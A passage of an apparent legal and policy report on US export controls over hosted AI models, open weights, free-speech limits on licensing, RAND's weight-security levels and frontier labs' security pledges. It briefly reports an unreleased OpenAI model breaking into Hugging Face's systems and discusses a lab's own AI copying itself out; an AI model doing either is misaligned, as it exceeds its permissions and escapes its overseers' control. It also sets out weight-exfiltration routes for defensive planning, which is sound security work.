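Access from abroad raises a separate question, because sending a controlled item out of the country is an export even if nobody inspects it. But when someone abroad uses a model hosted on a server in Virginia, the weights stay there and only the answer crosses the border. BIS has long treated cloud software similarly. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use as an export as long as the user received no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter, and Mayer Brown says companies rely on them widely.

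The department could reply that a hosted model is different because customers can distil it, whereas competitors can't usually learn how to reproduce ordinary cloud software by using it. Anthropic would find it awkward to resist this argument because it has complained about distillation by Chinese labs.

The Harvard essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it through slow and difficult work. By the same reasoning, a model's answers should not count as a release just because they could be used for distillation. The comparison is limited, because sending object code abroad is still an export. Even so, a customer who asks for help with a spreadsheet has not distilled the model, so the argument from distillation supports, at most, a control on very large collections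 of answers.

The theory that access is an export therefore looks weak. The Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch", while Rozenshtein finds at least a plausible legal framework for the order as a whole. Much of that difference comes from his second category, dangerous answers.

### Answers as controlled technology

Some model answers can clearly be exports. If a model writes usable instructions for making a controlled radar component and sends them to a customer in Iran, technology has left the country, and it makes no difference that a machine wrote the instructions. This theory does not require showing that the answer reveals anything about the model.

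Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes an experiment by the Law Reform Institute and a specialist in the State Department's rules on military technology. The Institute put plain questions, with no jailbreaks, to public models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that the specialist judged likely to be export-controlled, in at least one category of military equipment. Nobody checked the answers by building anything from them, so the experiment shows that models can produce information of a controlled kind but gives much less evidence of how useful that information is.

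The article argues that the developer is the exporter in such a case because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards to apply. Civil liability is strict, so a developer might owe a penalty even when a user tricked the model into answering. The developer can't easily avoid this by checking each answer first, because classifying one piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about.

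This theory is better than treating all access as an export, but it supports a much narrower order. The letter did not mention particular answers or say which controlled items they would help someone build. As Rozenshtein explains, a blanket ban would also need the argument that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, so the only safe course was to block all answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were that weak.

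### The case that ended early

A court nearly got to decide this question. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a suit by an American company that sells legal software and has developers in Canada. The company, Legion, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to strike down the order. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion argued that the order went beyond what that Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions, allow (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*).

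IEEPA came up because sanctions sometimes cover services that export controls do not. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia, for example, already cover some cloud services. But Congress barred the use of IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", and Legion argued that this category includes Fable and its answers.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether access to a hosted model is an export, and the department never withdrew its theory.

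Congress could settle the question by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat it as a sign that BIS lacks the power today. The bill is modest evidence of what existing law means, since some members may have voted for it just to remove a doubt. It is, however, consistent with BIS's own three opinions.

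For now, the threat of a letter may matter more than whether the letter is legal. On 26 June another developer, OpenAI, released new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes this as the administration extending its restrictions to GPT-5.6. OpenAI, as quoted by Mayer Brown, called the delay a "short-term step" taken while it worked with the government. A company has a strong reason to agree to such a request after seeing a competitor lose its best product in an evening.

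### Weights that anyone can download

The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model and advertised that any business could download and run them without worrying about borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser present the release as a response to the order. Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so the order is a better explanation for the advertising than for the release. But once the weights were public, no government could have shut GLM-5.2 down by sending its developer a letter.

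American export rules mostly stop applying to a file once it is public. Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology or software is "published", and no longer subject to the regulations, when it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on an open website is enough. The entry for closed weights that BIS created in January 2025 also excluded published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises this exclusion for leaving most open-source AI development uncontrolled. The result can look perverse, because a lab may need a licence to send its weights to one foreign company but not to publish them worldwide.

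The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could have defended Fable under this exclusion as software that was already widely available. That seems doubtful, because millions of people could use Fable but none could download it, so the model was not published in the sense the exclusion requires. Fable's answers do not automatically qualify either, because each one goes to a single customer.

Section 734.7 also does not specify who must do the publishing. If a thief posts a closed model's weights on a file-sharing network, people who download them later can argue that the weights are now published and therefore no longer subject to export rules. The thief could not use that argument for any illegal transfer he made beforehand. If the argument succeeded, export controls, like trade secret law, would offer the least protection after a public leak, which is the worst kind.

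Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Hardware is an obvious candidate because a large model is useless without the chips to run it, and BIS's November 2026 rule restricts advanced chips for some foreign data centres. The rule does little about smaller models that run on ordinary computers.

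The other point at which BIS could act is before release, when the developer has the only copies. It can't do this with a Chinese lab that trains on its own machines. It can with an American lab, but an ordinary licence requirement might not stop the lab from publishing, because published weights fall outside the regulations. BIS would probably have to narrow the exclusion for published material first. It has already done this for one kind of file. Instructions for making a gun that are ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool stay under control even after someone posts them online. Weights are similar in that a computer can use them without a person reading them.

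### Would a licence to publish be censorship?

A licence requirement for publishing weights would probably face a challenge under the US First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules requiring official permission before speaking. If weights are speech, requiring a licence to release them is a prior restraint.

A similar dispute arose in the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program and the government told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth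 Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

Those courts stressed that programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other, which nobody does with weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argued that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the legal risks of licensing AI models, similarly predicts that the First Amendment will protect a model's algorithms but not its weights.

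An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view. It argues that language models have a claim to count as "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and produce more of it, and that laws restricting them should therefore have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. The essay admits that this is contestable. One difficulty is that a model's output may not be anybody's message. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul the best Beatle, an opinion that the user and everyone at OpenAI might reject. The article does not claim, however, that weights and outputs fall entirely outside the First Amendment.

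The argument for treating weights as ordinary speech seems weaker than the argument for source code. But some people who publish weights are plainly communicating. For example, a university group that releases a model so other scientists can study how it works is doing something close to publishing its data. A court might protect that release and still uphold a rule aimed at a model's dangerous capabilities.

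In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system even so. The Supreme Court gave an example of such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed time, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove there that the film was not protected by the First Amendment. The June letter had no comparable protections. It applied "until further notice", set no deadline for a decision, and left Anthropic to apply for permission.

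The First Amendment objection mainly helps developers who want to publish their own weights, and is little help to a thief. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but held that a court could forbid someone from posting it if it contained a stolen trade secret that was still secret.

### What the order required for weight security

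The first of Lutnick's three letters restricted who could access the models. Public accounts of the letters do not describe any requirement for how Anthropic stored its weights, such as better encryption, fewer copies or an alarm on large transfers. By contrast, the abandoned 2025 rule had made its licence exception depend on secure storage.

The settlement is vaguer. "Security risks" could include a break-in, and Anthropic would presumably have to report a theft of the weights as malicious activity. But the dispute was about jailbreaks, and Anthropic's own list of commitments covers early government access to new models, sharing information about misuse, joint research, and a voluntary "security and evaluation standard" for the industry. Of these, only the standard might one day cover weight storage.

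The order did restrict some potential insiders, because while it was in force Anthropic could not let foreign employees work with the two models, including their weights, without a licence. It did not cover citizens or permanent residents, who make up many of the foreign-born staff at leading labs, so Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate its effect when they object that up to 70 percent of technical staff there are foreign-born. Nationality is also a poor guide to who might steal the weights. An American engineer could copy them as easily as a Canadian with the same permissions, and keeping a Canadian security engineer away from the weights could make them less safe.

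The order also had little effect on thieves, because an "is informed" letter binds the company that receives it. A foreign hacker would probably have needed a licence only if some other rule required one. Anthropic would have broken the order if it had sent unencrypted weights to a new data centre abroad without a licence, even by accident, but probably not if it had been hacked, for the same reasons that apply to any lab whose weights are stolen.

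Export controls therefore treat two security failures differently. If a user tricks a model into writing controlled technical information, the developer's own server sends it abroad, and the developer may be strictly liable for the export. If a hacker steals the whole model, the hacker is the exporter. Yet the theft could do far more damage. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, and the classifiers that the government spent eighteen days arguing about are separate systems that a thief could leave out when running his own copy.

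## What the five security levels require

Trade secret law requires reasonable measures without listing them, and American export rules no longer include a storage condition for weights. A lab that wants to know what would stop a particular kind of thief has to turn to a security standard. One such standard, in RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, has five levels, SL1 to SL5, and lists the measures RAND thought a lab would need at least to reach each one.

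### How RAND built the scale

RAND's five classes of attacker differ in operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, reprint the definitions, which are roughly as follows:

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
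|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hacker | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hacker | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal gang, industrial spy or disgruntled employee | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Intelligence service on a standard operation | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million |
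| OC5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Each security level corresponds to the attacker class with the same number, so an SL3 system should stop an OC3 attacker. OC3 includes both an employee who may have little money and no hacking skill but already has access to the weights, and a criminal gang that has money and skill but no access. RAND put both in the same class because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the defences only partly overlap.

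RAND then listed 38 methods of attack. Each method needed evidence of real use, support from most of the experts who commented on it, or testimony from several experts about uses that remain secret. Experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in one operation against an average technology company with only basic defences. They objected to some of the draft ratings and argued about them in workshops. RAND assigned each defence to the lowest level at which the matching attacker had a realistic chance of using the attack. For example, if only intelligence services could manage an attack, the defence against it first appears at SL4.

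The ratings are informed opinion, since nobody tested how often the attacks worked. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND rejected opinions that a known attack contradicted, and otherwise estimated the experts' central view without calculating an exact average.

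The experts largely agreed about which measures belong in SL1 and SL2, and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5, with some thinking the SL3 measures would stop every attacker and others thinking no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### From basic hygiene to an isolated network

A lab reaches SL1 mostly by using modern commercial products properly. It stores the weights with an ordinary cloud provider, encrypts them, lets only the relevant staff open them and records who does. Employees log in with a password and a second proof of identity, and the lab installs software updates within about two weeks. These measures should stop hobbyists and people who attack thousands of targets at random, but they would not reliably stop a professional who spent a few weeks attacking the lab.

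SL2 should stop a professional attacker, as well as capable groups that make only a moderate effort. The lab keeps weights on servers, never on laptops, stores the encryption keys in a dedicated system, and records all access to the weights in a log that nobody can edit. An outside firm tests the defences, and a security team is on call day and night. Most of this is good practice at any technology company, but it is hard to apply everywhere, and one forgotten copy on a badly protected server can expose the weights despite the other protections. SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a lab at this level.

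At SL3, the lab keeps the weights in a few central places, and even authorised staff can work with them only in ways that make copying difficult. RAND suggests three ways: staff can use a reviewed interface that returns the model's answers but not its weights, run any code they like on a machine that releases very little data, or work on an isolated computer in a room that no storage device can enter or leave. Only about 20 people can make a full copy, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. The lab also checks employees' backgrounds and hires elite outside hackers to test how far they can get with staff credentials.

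A lab that limits how much data each person can take off a machine also needs to cap everyone's combined output. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may take out one gigabyte a month, so one person would need more than 80 years to copy a one-terabyte model. But RAND suggests allowing perhaps 50 such accounts, and a hacker who took over all of them could copy the model in 20 months. A compressed copy can still work well, and RAND advises labs to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file. Fifty accounts could export that much in two months. RAND suggests setting the combined cap below 1 percent of the weights' size per year.

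SL3 should stop criminal gangs, industrial spies and most insiders. Intelligence services have further advantages, including large stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the people who could fix them. At SL4, the lab therefore relies on hardware instead of software at the most critical points. It keeps the weights on physically separate machines, whose outgoing cables are too slow to carry more than a small part of the weights in a year. The lab should also use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip that runs only approved code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this, though in 2024 the versions for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks.

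An SL4 lab also has to change how it makes decisions. RAND recommends about 100 security staff, at least ten with experience of state hackers, and a security team that can veto products and working practices. The lab vets its investors, since a state could use an investment to press for access. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet SL4's storage requirements. Even an SL4 lab remains exposed to a state that makes attacking it a top priority and spends years on the effort, perhaps by tampering with equipment before delivery or by reading faint electromagnetic signals from the machines.

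SL5 is for that attacker. RAND describes systems at the first four levels as able to "likely" stop their attackers, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The lab must keep every copy of the weights either on a network with no outside connection or inside a tamperproof device that can run the model but cannot output its weights. Armed guards must protect the site, nobody may work with the system alone, and the lab must make its own hardware and software or buy them only from extremely reliable suppliers. In 2024, RAND judged that no lab could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

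Distillation remains possible even with the tamperproof device. RAND's analysis also mostly assumes a foreign thief. A lab would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government were willing to use its domestic powers to get them.

### One engineer at two labs

Suppose an engineer who works on a two-terabyte model decides to sell it. She has a valid account, and her job involves the weights.

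At an SL2 lab, everyone on the relevant development team may have direct access to the weights. A team member who wanted to sell them could log in with her hardware key and copy the file to another company server for her research, which the lab allows. Sending it from there to a server outside the company would break the rules, and the lab's commercial network software might detect the transfer. But SL2 doesn't require a ban on reading the whole file, a cap on outgoing data or an automatic alarm for unusual activity around the weights. The log would probably identify her once someone had a reason to check it, but the buyer would already have the model by then.

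At an SL4 lab, a researcher normally sends requests to separate machines and gets back only results. If her research requires direct access to the weights, she works on an isolated computer in a room where she can't take a phone or a drive. She could try to change the access control software so that it leaks the weights, but a second person would have to approve the change, and her colleagues would have at least 24 hours to spot it. Going to the data centre would not help much, because even two people can't reach the machines without further approval.

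If she got past all of that, the slow cables would still limit how fast she could copy the weights. RAND suggests capping transfers for all users together at about 5 percent of the weights' size per year, which is 100 gigabytes for this model, so a full copy would take 20 years. But RAND also warns that a model may work reasonably well with 4 bits per number, which is a quarter of the size if the original uses 16, and that a quarter of some models' weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Combining the two would shrink her target to about 125 gigabytes, or 15 months of the lab's whole allowance. RAND tells labs to account for such reductions when they set limits, and says the 5 percent figure needs more research.

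The SL4 lab has made the theft slow and likely to fail, but the engineer could still recruit the colleagues whose approval she needs. She could also sell what she knows about how the lab built the model, without taking the weights.

### Why know-how is harder to guard

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A thief who steals a training method gets no working model, but can use the method in every model built later, given the necessary chips, data and engineers. Such methods are valuable. Each year, the study reports, better algorithms have roughly tripled what developers can get from the same computing power.

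An insight may be only a few lines of code, and it exists in documents, slides, chat messages and the heads of everyone who works with it. A cap on outgoing data does not stop someone from describing it in conversation. The recorder that prosecutors say an OpenAI engineer hid in a conference room could have captured an insight. Some of the most valuable insights are also among the smallest. Participants in the study said the attention mechanism, a central part of modern language models, is simple enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call.

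The study drew on 20 experts and a workshop in May 2025. It lists 44 attack methods, including six that matter mainly for know-how, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or drawing a secret out of an employee in conversation. The experts thought even amateurs could use several of the 44, because these depend more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

The main defence is to divide the knowledge into compartments so that few people know all of it. At the second of the study's five insight levels, the lab shares sensitive research only with teams that need it. The third adds formal compartments with their own confidentiality agreements. By the fourth, the lab restricts foreign travel, reviews what staff publish and bans AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. The fifth rules out remote work on protected insights, may require staff to live on site, and bars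 anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. That last rule would be especially hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas.

A lab can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. It might protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks a thief is more likely to want the weights. The Brass-Gershovich study leaves that decision to the lab and does not specify which insights deserve protection.

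### A draft standard for the top level

RAND's list for SL5 was a starting point, and in March 2026 the SL5 Task Force published a more detailed draft. The task force is a non-profit that brings together security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data centre companies. It thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, but notes that this does not mean they endorse everything in the draft.

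*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An overlay keeps the original text of each control, fills in the blanks that NIST leaves for each organisation, and adds guidance. For example, one NIST control requires two people to approve certain commands, which each organisation chooses for itself. Under the overlay, labs should concentrate on commands that involve the weights or their encryption keys, and one of the two people must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. A lab that already follows the NIST catalogue can therefore see what it would have to add.

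The June 2026 edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has 43 controls in ten families. These are only part of what SL5 would require, because the task force started with measures that labs must plan years ahead. It wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

One reason to start early is that a lab can't easily meet the building requirements in a data centre that is already full of chips. The draft borrows from American rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken shell, normally without windows, and the design must include shielding to stop radio signals from escaping.

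Chips take even longer. An SL5 chip has to protect the weights even if a hacker controls the computer around it, so it must be able to block that computer from its memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for this. The threat models for commercial chips also leave out physical attacks. A chipmaker has to include such features before it finalises a design, so a lab has to ask for them before the chip goes on sale.

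The draft also restricts where a lab can train. Each enclave, the innermost zone that holds the weights, has to fit in one building, and any transfer above the enclave's data limit must travel on encrypted physical media. That rule might prevent labs from splitting many large training runs across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might exchange updates once a day on physical media, but they call the idea speculative and ask for better ones.

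### Where the labs stand

In a public talk in May 2025 (*Security*), Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, put most frontier labs somewhere between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3. She thought a few very advanced labs might be starting on SL4, while some were much lower.

This was her own judgement from working with the companies, and she did not give evidence for any particular lab. She has unusual access, but she also leads a project that depends on labs needing to improve their security. She said in the same talk that researchers at labs sometimes still had weights on their own laptops, which SL2 forbids, so her estimate may even overstate the labs' security.

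The estimate is also more than a year old, and labs may have improved since. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote tentatively in 2026 that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. The evidence about the top level is stronger. Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or plan can make full use of a frontier system and also defend it against the most capable states. The task force's 2028 target for reaching that level also suggests that labs have not yet reached it.

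### Can anyone check?

A lab's claim to have reached SL4 is a prediction about how it would fare if a foreign intelligence service attacked it. An auditor can check whether the lab has bought the slow cables and hired the staff, but not whether these measures would be enough to stop the attack. RAND acknowledged this difficulty and described its lists of security measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It intended the lists to show a lab where it falls well short of what experts expect, and a lab could reasonably replace some measures with others that do the same job.

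Practice attacks help test a lab's security. If hired hackers get the weights, the lab is clearly below its claimed level, but if they fail, they may have been less capable than the real attacker. No private firm can match an OC5 operation, so Nevo proposes that the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems every quarter. They would use zero-days, physical break-ins and insider credentials, and the lab would have to fix serious flaws quickly. These attacks would be a much better test than an audit, although the agencies would need to reveal some of their methods to the labs.

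The draft standard does less to solve this problem. It adapts government rules for secure buildings but lets the company's own security chief or site manager approve the building. Outsiders would have to trust the company's assessment, and even an honest internal review could miss a weakness that nobody at the lab had thought of.

### Protecting a model that people use

Most customers reach a model over the internet, and in 2024 RAND did not think standard products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It proposed a tamperproof device modelled on the hardware that banks and others use to guard encryption keys. RAND knew of no such device for AI, and did not resolve how thousands of them would work together or how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from the results. In 2025, Thiergart was still asking whether a lab could run a model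 for users at all under SL5.

The 2026 draft avoids the problem by keeping public services off the protected network. Thiergart and colleagues envision a lab where AI does most of the research, and they expect such a model to be worth more to the company in internal use than on sale. That may be right for the most powerful models, but a lab that wanted to sell the same model to the public would have to put a copy somewhere less secure, and a thief would target that copy. SL5 therefore looks achievable, with years of work, for a model that a lab keeps to itself, but nobody has shown that it is achievable for one that millions of people use.

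Even when a model is private, researchers need to take some results out. The draft's data limit works because the weights are much larger than those results, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that a lab would need other controls if that stopped being true. They also doubt that private companies can vet their own staff well enough to keep out foreign agents, and say the government might have to help.

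### Attackers with AI

RAND defines its classes by number of people and budget, which made sense when hacking took skilled people. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart pointed out that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in Linux, the operating system on most servers. The model behind Fable and Mythos, released a year later, is better than most human experts at finding such flaws. Ten criminals with a model like that might find as many flaws as a hundred people without one.

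Unlike an intelligence service, the gang still can't tap a phone network, place trained agents in a lab's workforce or count on its government for legal cover. AI therefore probably weakens the software defences in SL2 and SL3 more than the physical ones. For example, SL2 allows 21 days to install security updates on the systems that serve customers, which looks far too long if a model can turn a newly announced flaw into an attack within hours.

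RAND said in 2024 that its ratings described the present and that its lists would need correcting. The definitions of the levels can stay the same, since SL3 still means security against criminal gangs, however good they get. But the lists of measures go out of date, so a lab that met the 2024 list for SL3 may no longer be at SL3. Defenders can use AI too, but Nevo expects them to adopt it more slowly than attackers because they have to test new tools and get them approved.

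A lab's own AI could also try to copy itself out of the lab. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider. They think many of the defences against states would work against it, but the first draft has no measures specifically for it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues raise a more ordinary risk, that a coding assistant with access to everything might show employees secrets from compartments they don't belong to.

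### The price in research speed

Many researchers study a model by looking directly at its weights, and RAND found that popular tools for this work don't fit any of the arrangements it allows at SL3. Under the draft SL5 standard, nobody can write and run code interactively next to the weights. Researchers must first submit each program for testing and signing, so a quick experiment could take much longer.

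RAND's experts disagreed about how much of this is necessary. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They were just as divided over limits on outgoing data. RAND argues that better interfaces remove much of the conflict, which is convincing for engineers who only run the model but less so for those who study its internals.

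Thiergart objected in 2025 to copying the government's methods. She said that security clearances take too long for the AI industry, that strict compartments would reduce productivity too much, and that top engineers would refuse to move to a data centre in the desert. Her task force's draft is meant to address these objections. It lets researchers work from secure offices in cities such as San Francisco and AI models run experiments in confined areas outside the enclaves without a full human review of the code.

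The conflict is sharper for know-how, because the restrictions apply to conversation and travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that people who wanted strong security and people who stressed its expense mostly agreed that it was both necessary and expensive. They disagreed about whether a particular lab's secrets were worth the expense.

Nevo and the task force both reply that a lab can prepare for SL5 without adopting it yet. It can order the chips and put up the buildings that SL5 requires, keep working at its usual speed, and tighten the rules when a model becomes dangerous enough. This would slow research much less than running at SL5 from the start, though the buildings would still be expensive. It also depends on the lab recognising the dangerous model early. If switching to SL5 takes six months, the weights are less secure during that time, and a state that copies them before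 the switch is complete will still have them afterwards.

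## When a security standard binds a lab

RAND's security levels are only advice until a lab's promise or a law makes them binding, and some promises and laws are much more binding than others.

Suppose a lab's policy requires a second employee to approve every request to open the weights. To meet a deadline, a manager turns the approval step off for a month, and nobody steals anything. If the rule is only the lab's own policy, the lab can apologise or rewrite it. A law may require the lab to publish and follow a policy but let the lab decide what the policy contains. A stricter law would set the level of security itself. The strictest arrangement would also let an outsider inspect the lab and punish it. American rules on weights currently only require labs to publish and follow a policy, while the European Union has gone further.

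### What the labs promise on their own

Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework". For each dangerous ability it covers, the July 2026 version lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears only among the industry recommendations, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally", arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

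For itself, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, a set of safeguards it first applied in May 2025. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic describes the aim as making weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. It then lists the attackers it leaves out:

- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources
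- "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access

The last exclusion covers any engineer who works with the weights, even one who knows little about hacking. Some of the ten controls in the report, including limits on outgoing data and a second person's approval for access, would still make it harder for her to steal the weights, but Anthropic does not promise that they would stop her.

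Anthropic kept these exclusions in its next risk report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company said that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. It expects theft to become more tempting as it makes distillation and anonymous access harder. Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version of the report and did not say which six.

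A company can also change its own policy at a convenient time. Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded from the threats ASL-3 had to cover were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It widened the exclusion on 14 May and applied ASL-3 for the first time eight days later, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but Anthropic didn't need anyone outside the company to accept it before the change took effect.

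The older policy, the May 2025 version, was firmer in that it required Anthropic to evaluate whether it was highly protected against non-state thieves before deploying a model that needed ASL-3. Critics could at least argue that Anthropic had failed to meet that standard, though no one had the authority to settle the dispute. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* pointed out that the policy covered corporate espionage teams, which would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Those companies also supply cloud services to Anthropic, so stopping them is much harder than stopping an ordinary rival.

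Since February 2026, the policy has relied on risk reports and a public roadmap, whose goals Anthropic says are not hard commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the British research organisation GovAI finds the reports and roadmap valuable for transparency but notes that they still depend largely on self-reporting. GovAI also thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow.

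Anthropic's roadmap lets readers follow the company's progress in some detail, but they cannot hold it to a result. In May, Anthropic postponed a project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements first. In October it reported that it had built prototype research environments cut off from outside networks, but had done less on their physical security. Its next target is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It warns that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

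Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a different escape clause. When a model reaches a listed dangerous ability, Google either raises the security of its weights to a recommended level or decides that its existing security "is adequate". It can decide this on the grounds that other models with similar abilities are no better protected. If every lab used this test, each could justify its security by pointing to the others, and none would have to improve.

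In April, Google raised its recommendation for models that criminals or terrorists might misuse to "Security Level 2+", which the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes as RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. This level doesn't cover intelligence services. Unlike Anthropic, Google makes no obvious exception for insiders who handle the weights, though measures against insiders won't necessarily stop a determined one.

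OpenAI does not state how capable an attacker its protections should stop, and it does not name any attackers they are not meant to stop. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and access controls as protections for weights. To guard against insiders, OpenAI also screens and trains its staff and watches for unusual activity. After the 2025 revision of OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework, a critic asked the company, in the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, to state which threats it planned to withstand and to publish evidence, such as a statement that skilled testers had tried a particular attack and failed.

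OpenAI has since begun another rewrite of its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced it in August, after deciding that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Publish a framework, then follow it

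California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, made part of this voluntary practice mandatory. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

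The framework must describe how the developer approaches "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". "Unreleased" most naturally includes the weights of a closed model that millions of people use, because the developer has released access to the model but not the weights. The law does not specify which attackers the practices should stop, so a lab that published a framework with only basic protections, and followed it, would comply.

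In the example of the manager and the approval rule, SB 53 could matter if the lab's framework promises a second person's approval for every request. Turning that step off would then violate the framework and therefore the law. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a frontier lab. Anthropic's reported compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 works out to about $49 million a day, so the maximum penalty equals about half an hour of that spending. A month of unapproved access might count as many violations, but no court has decided how to count them.

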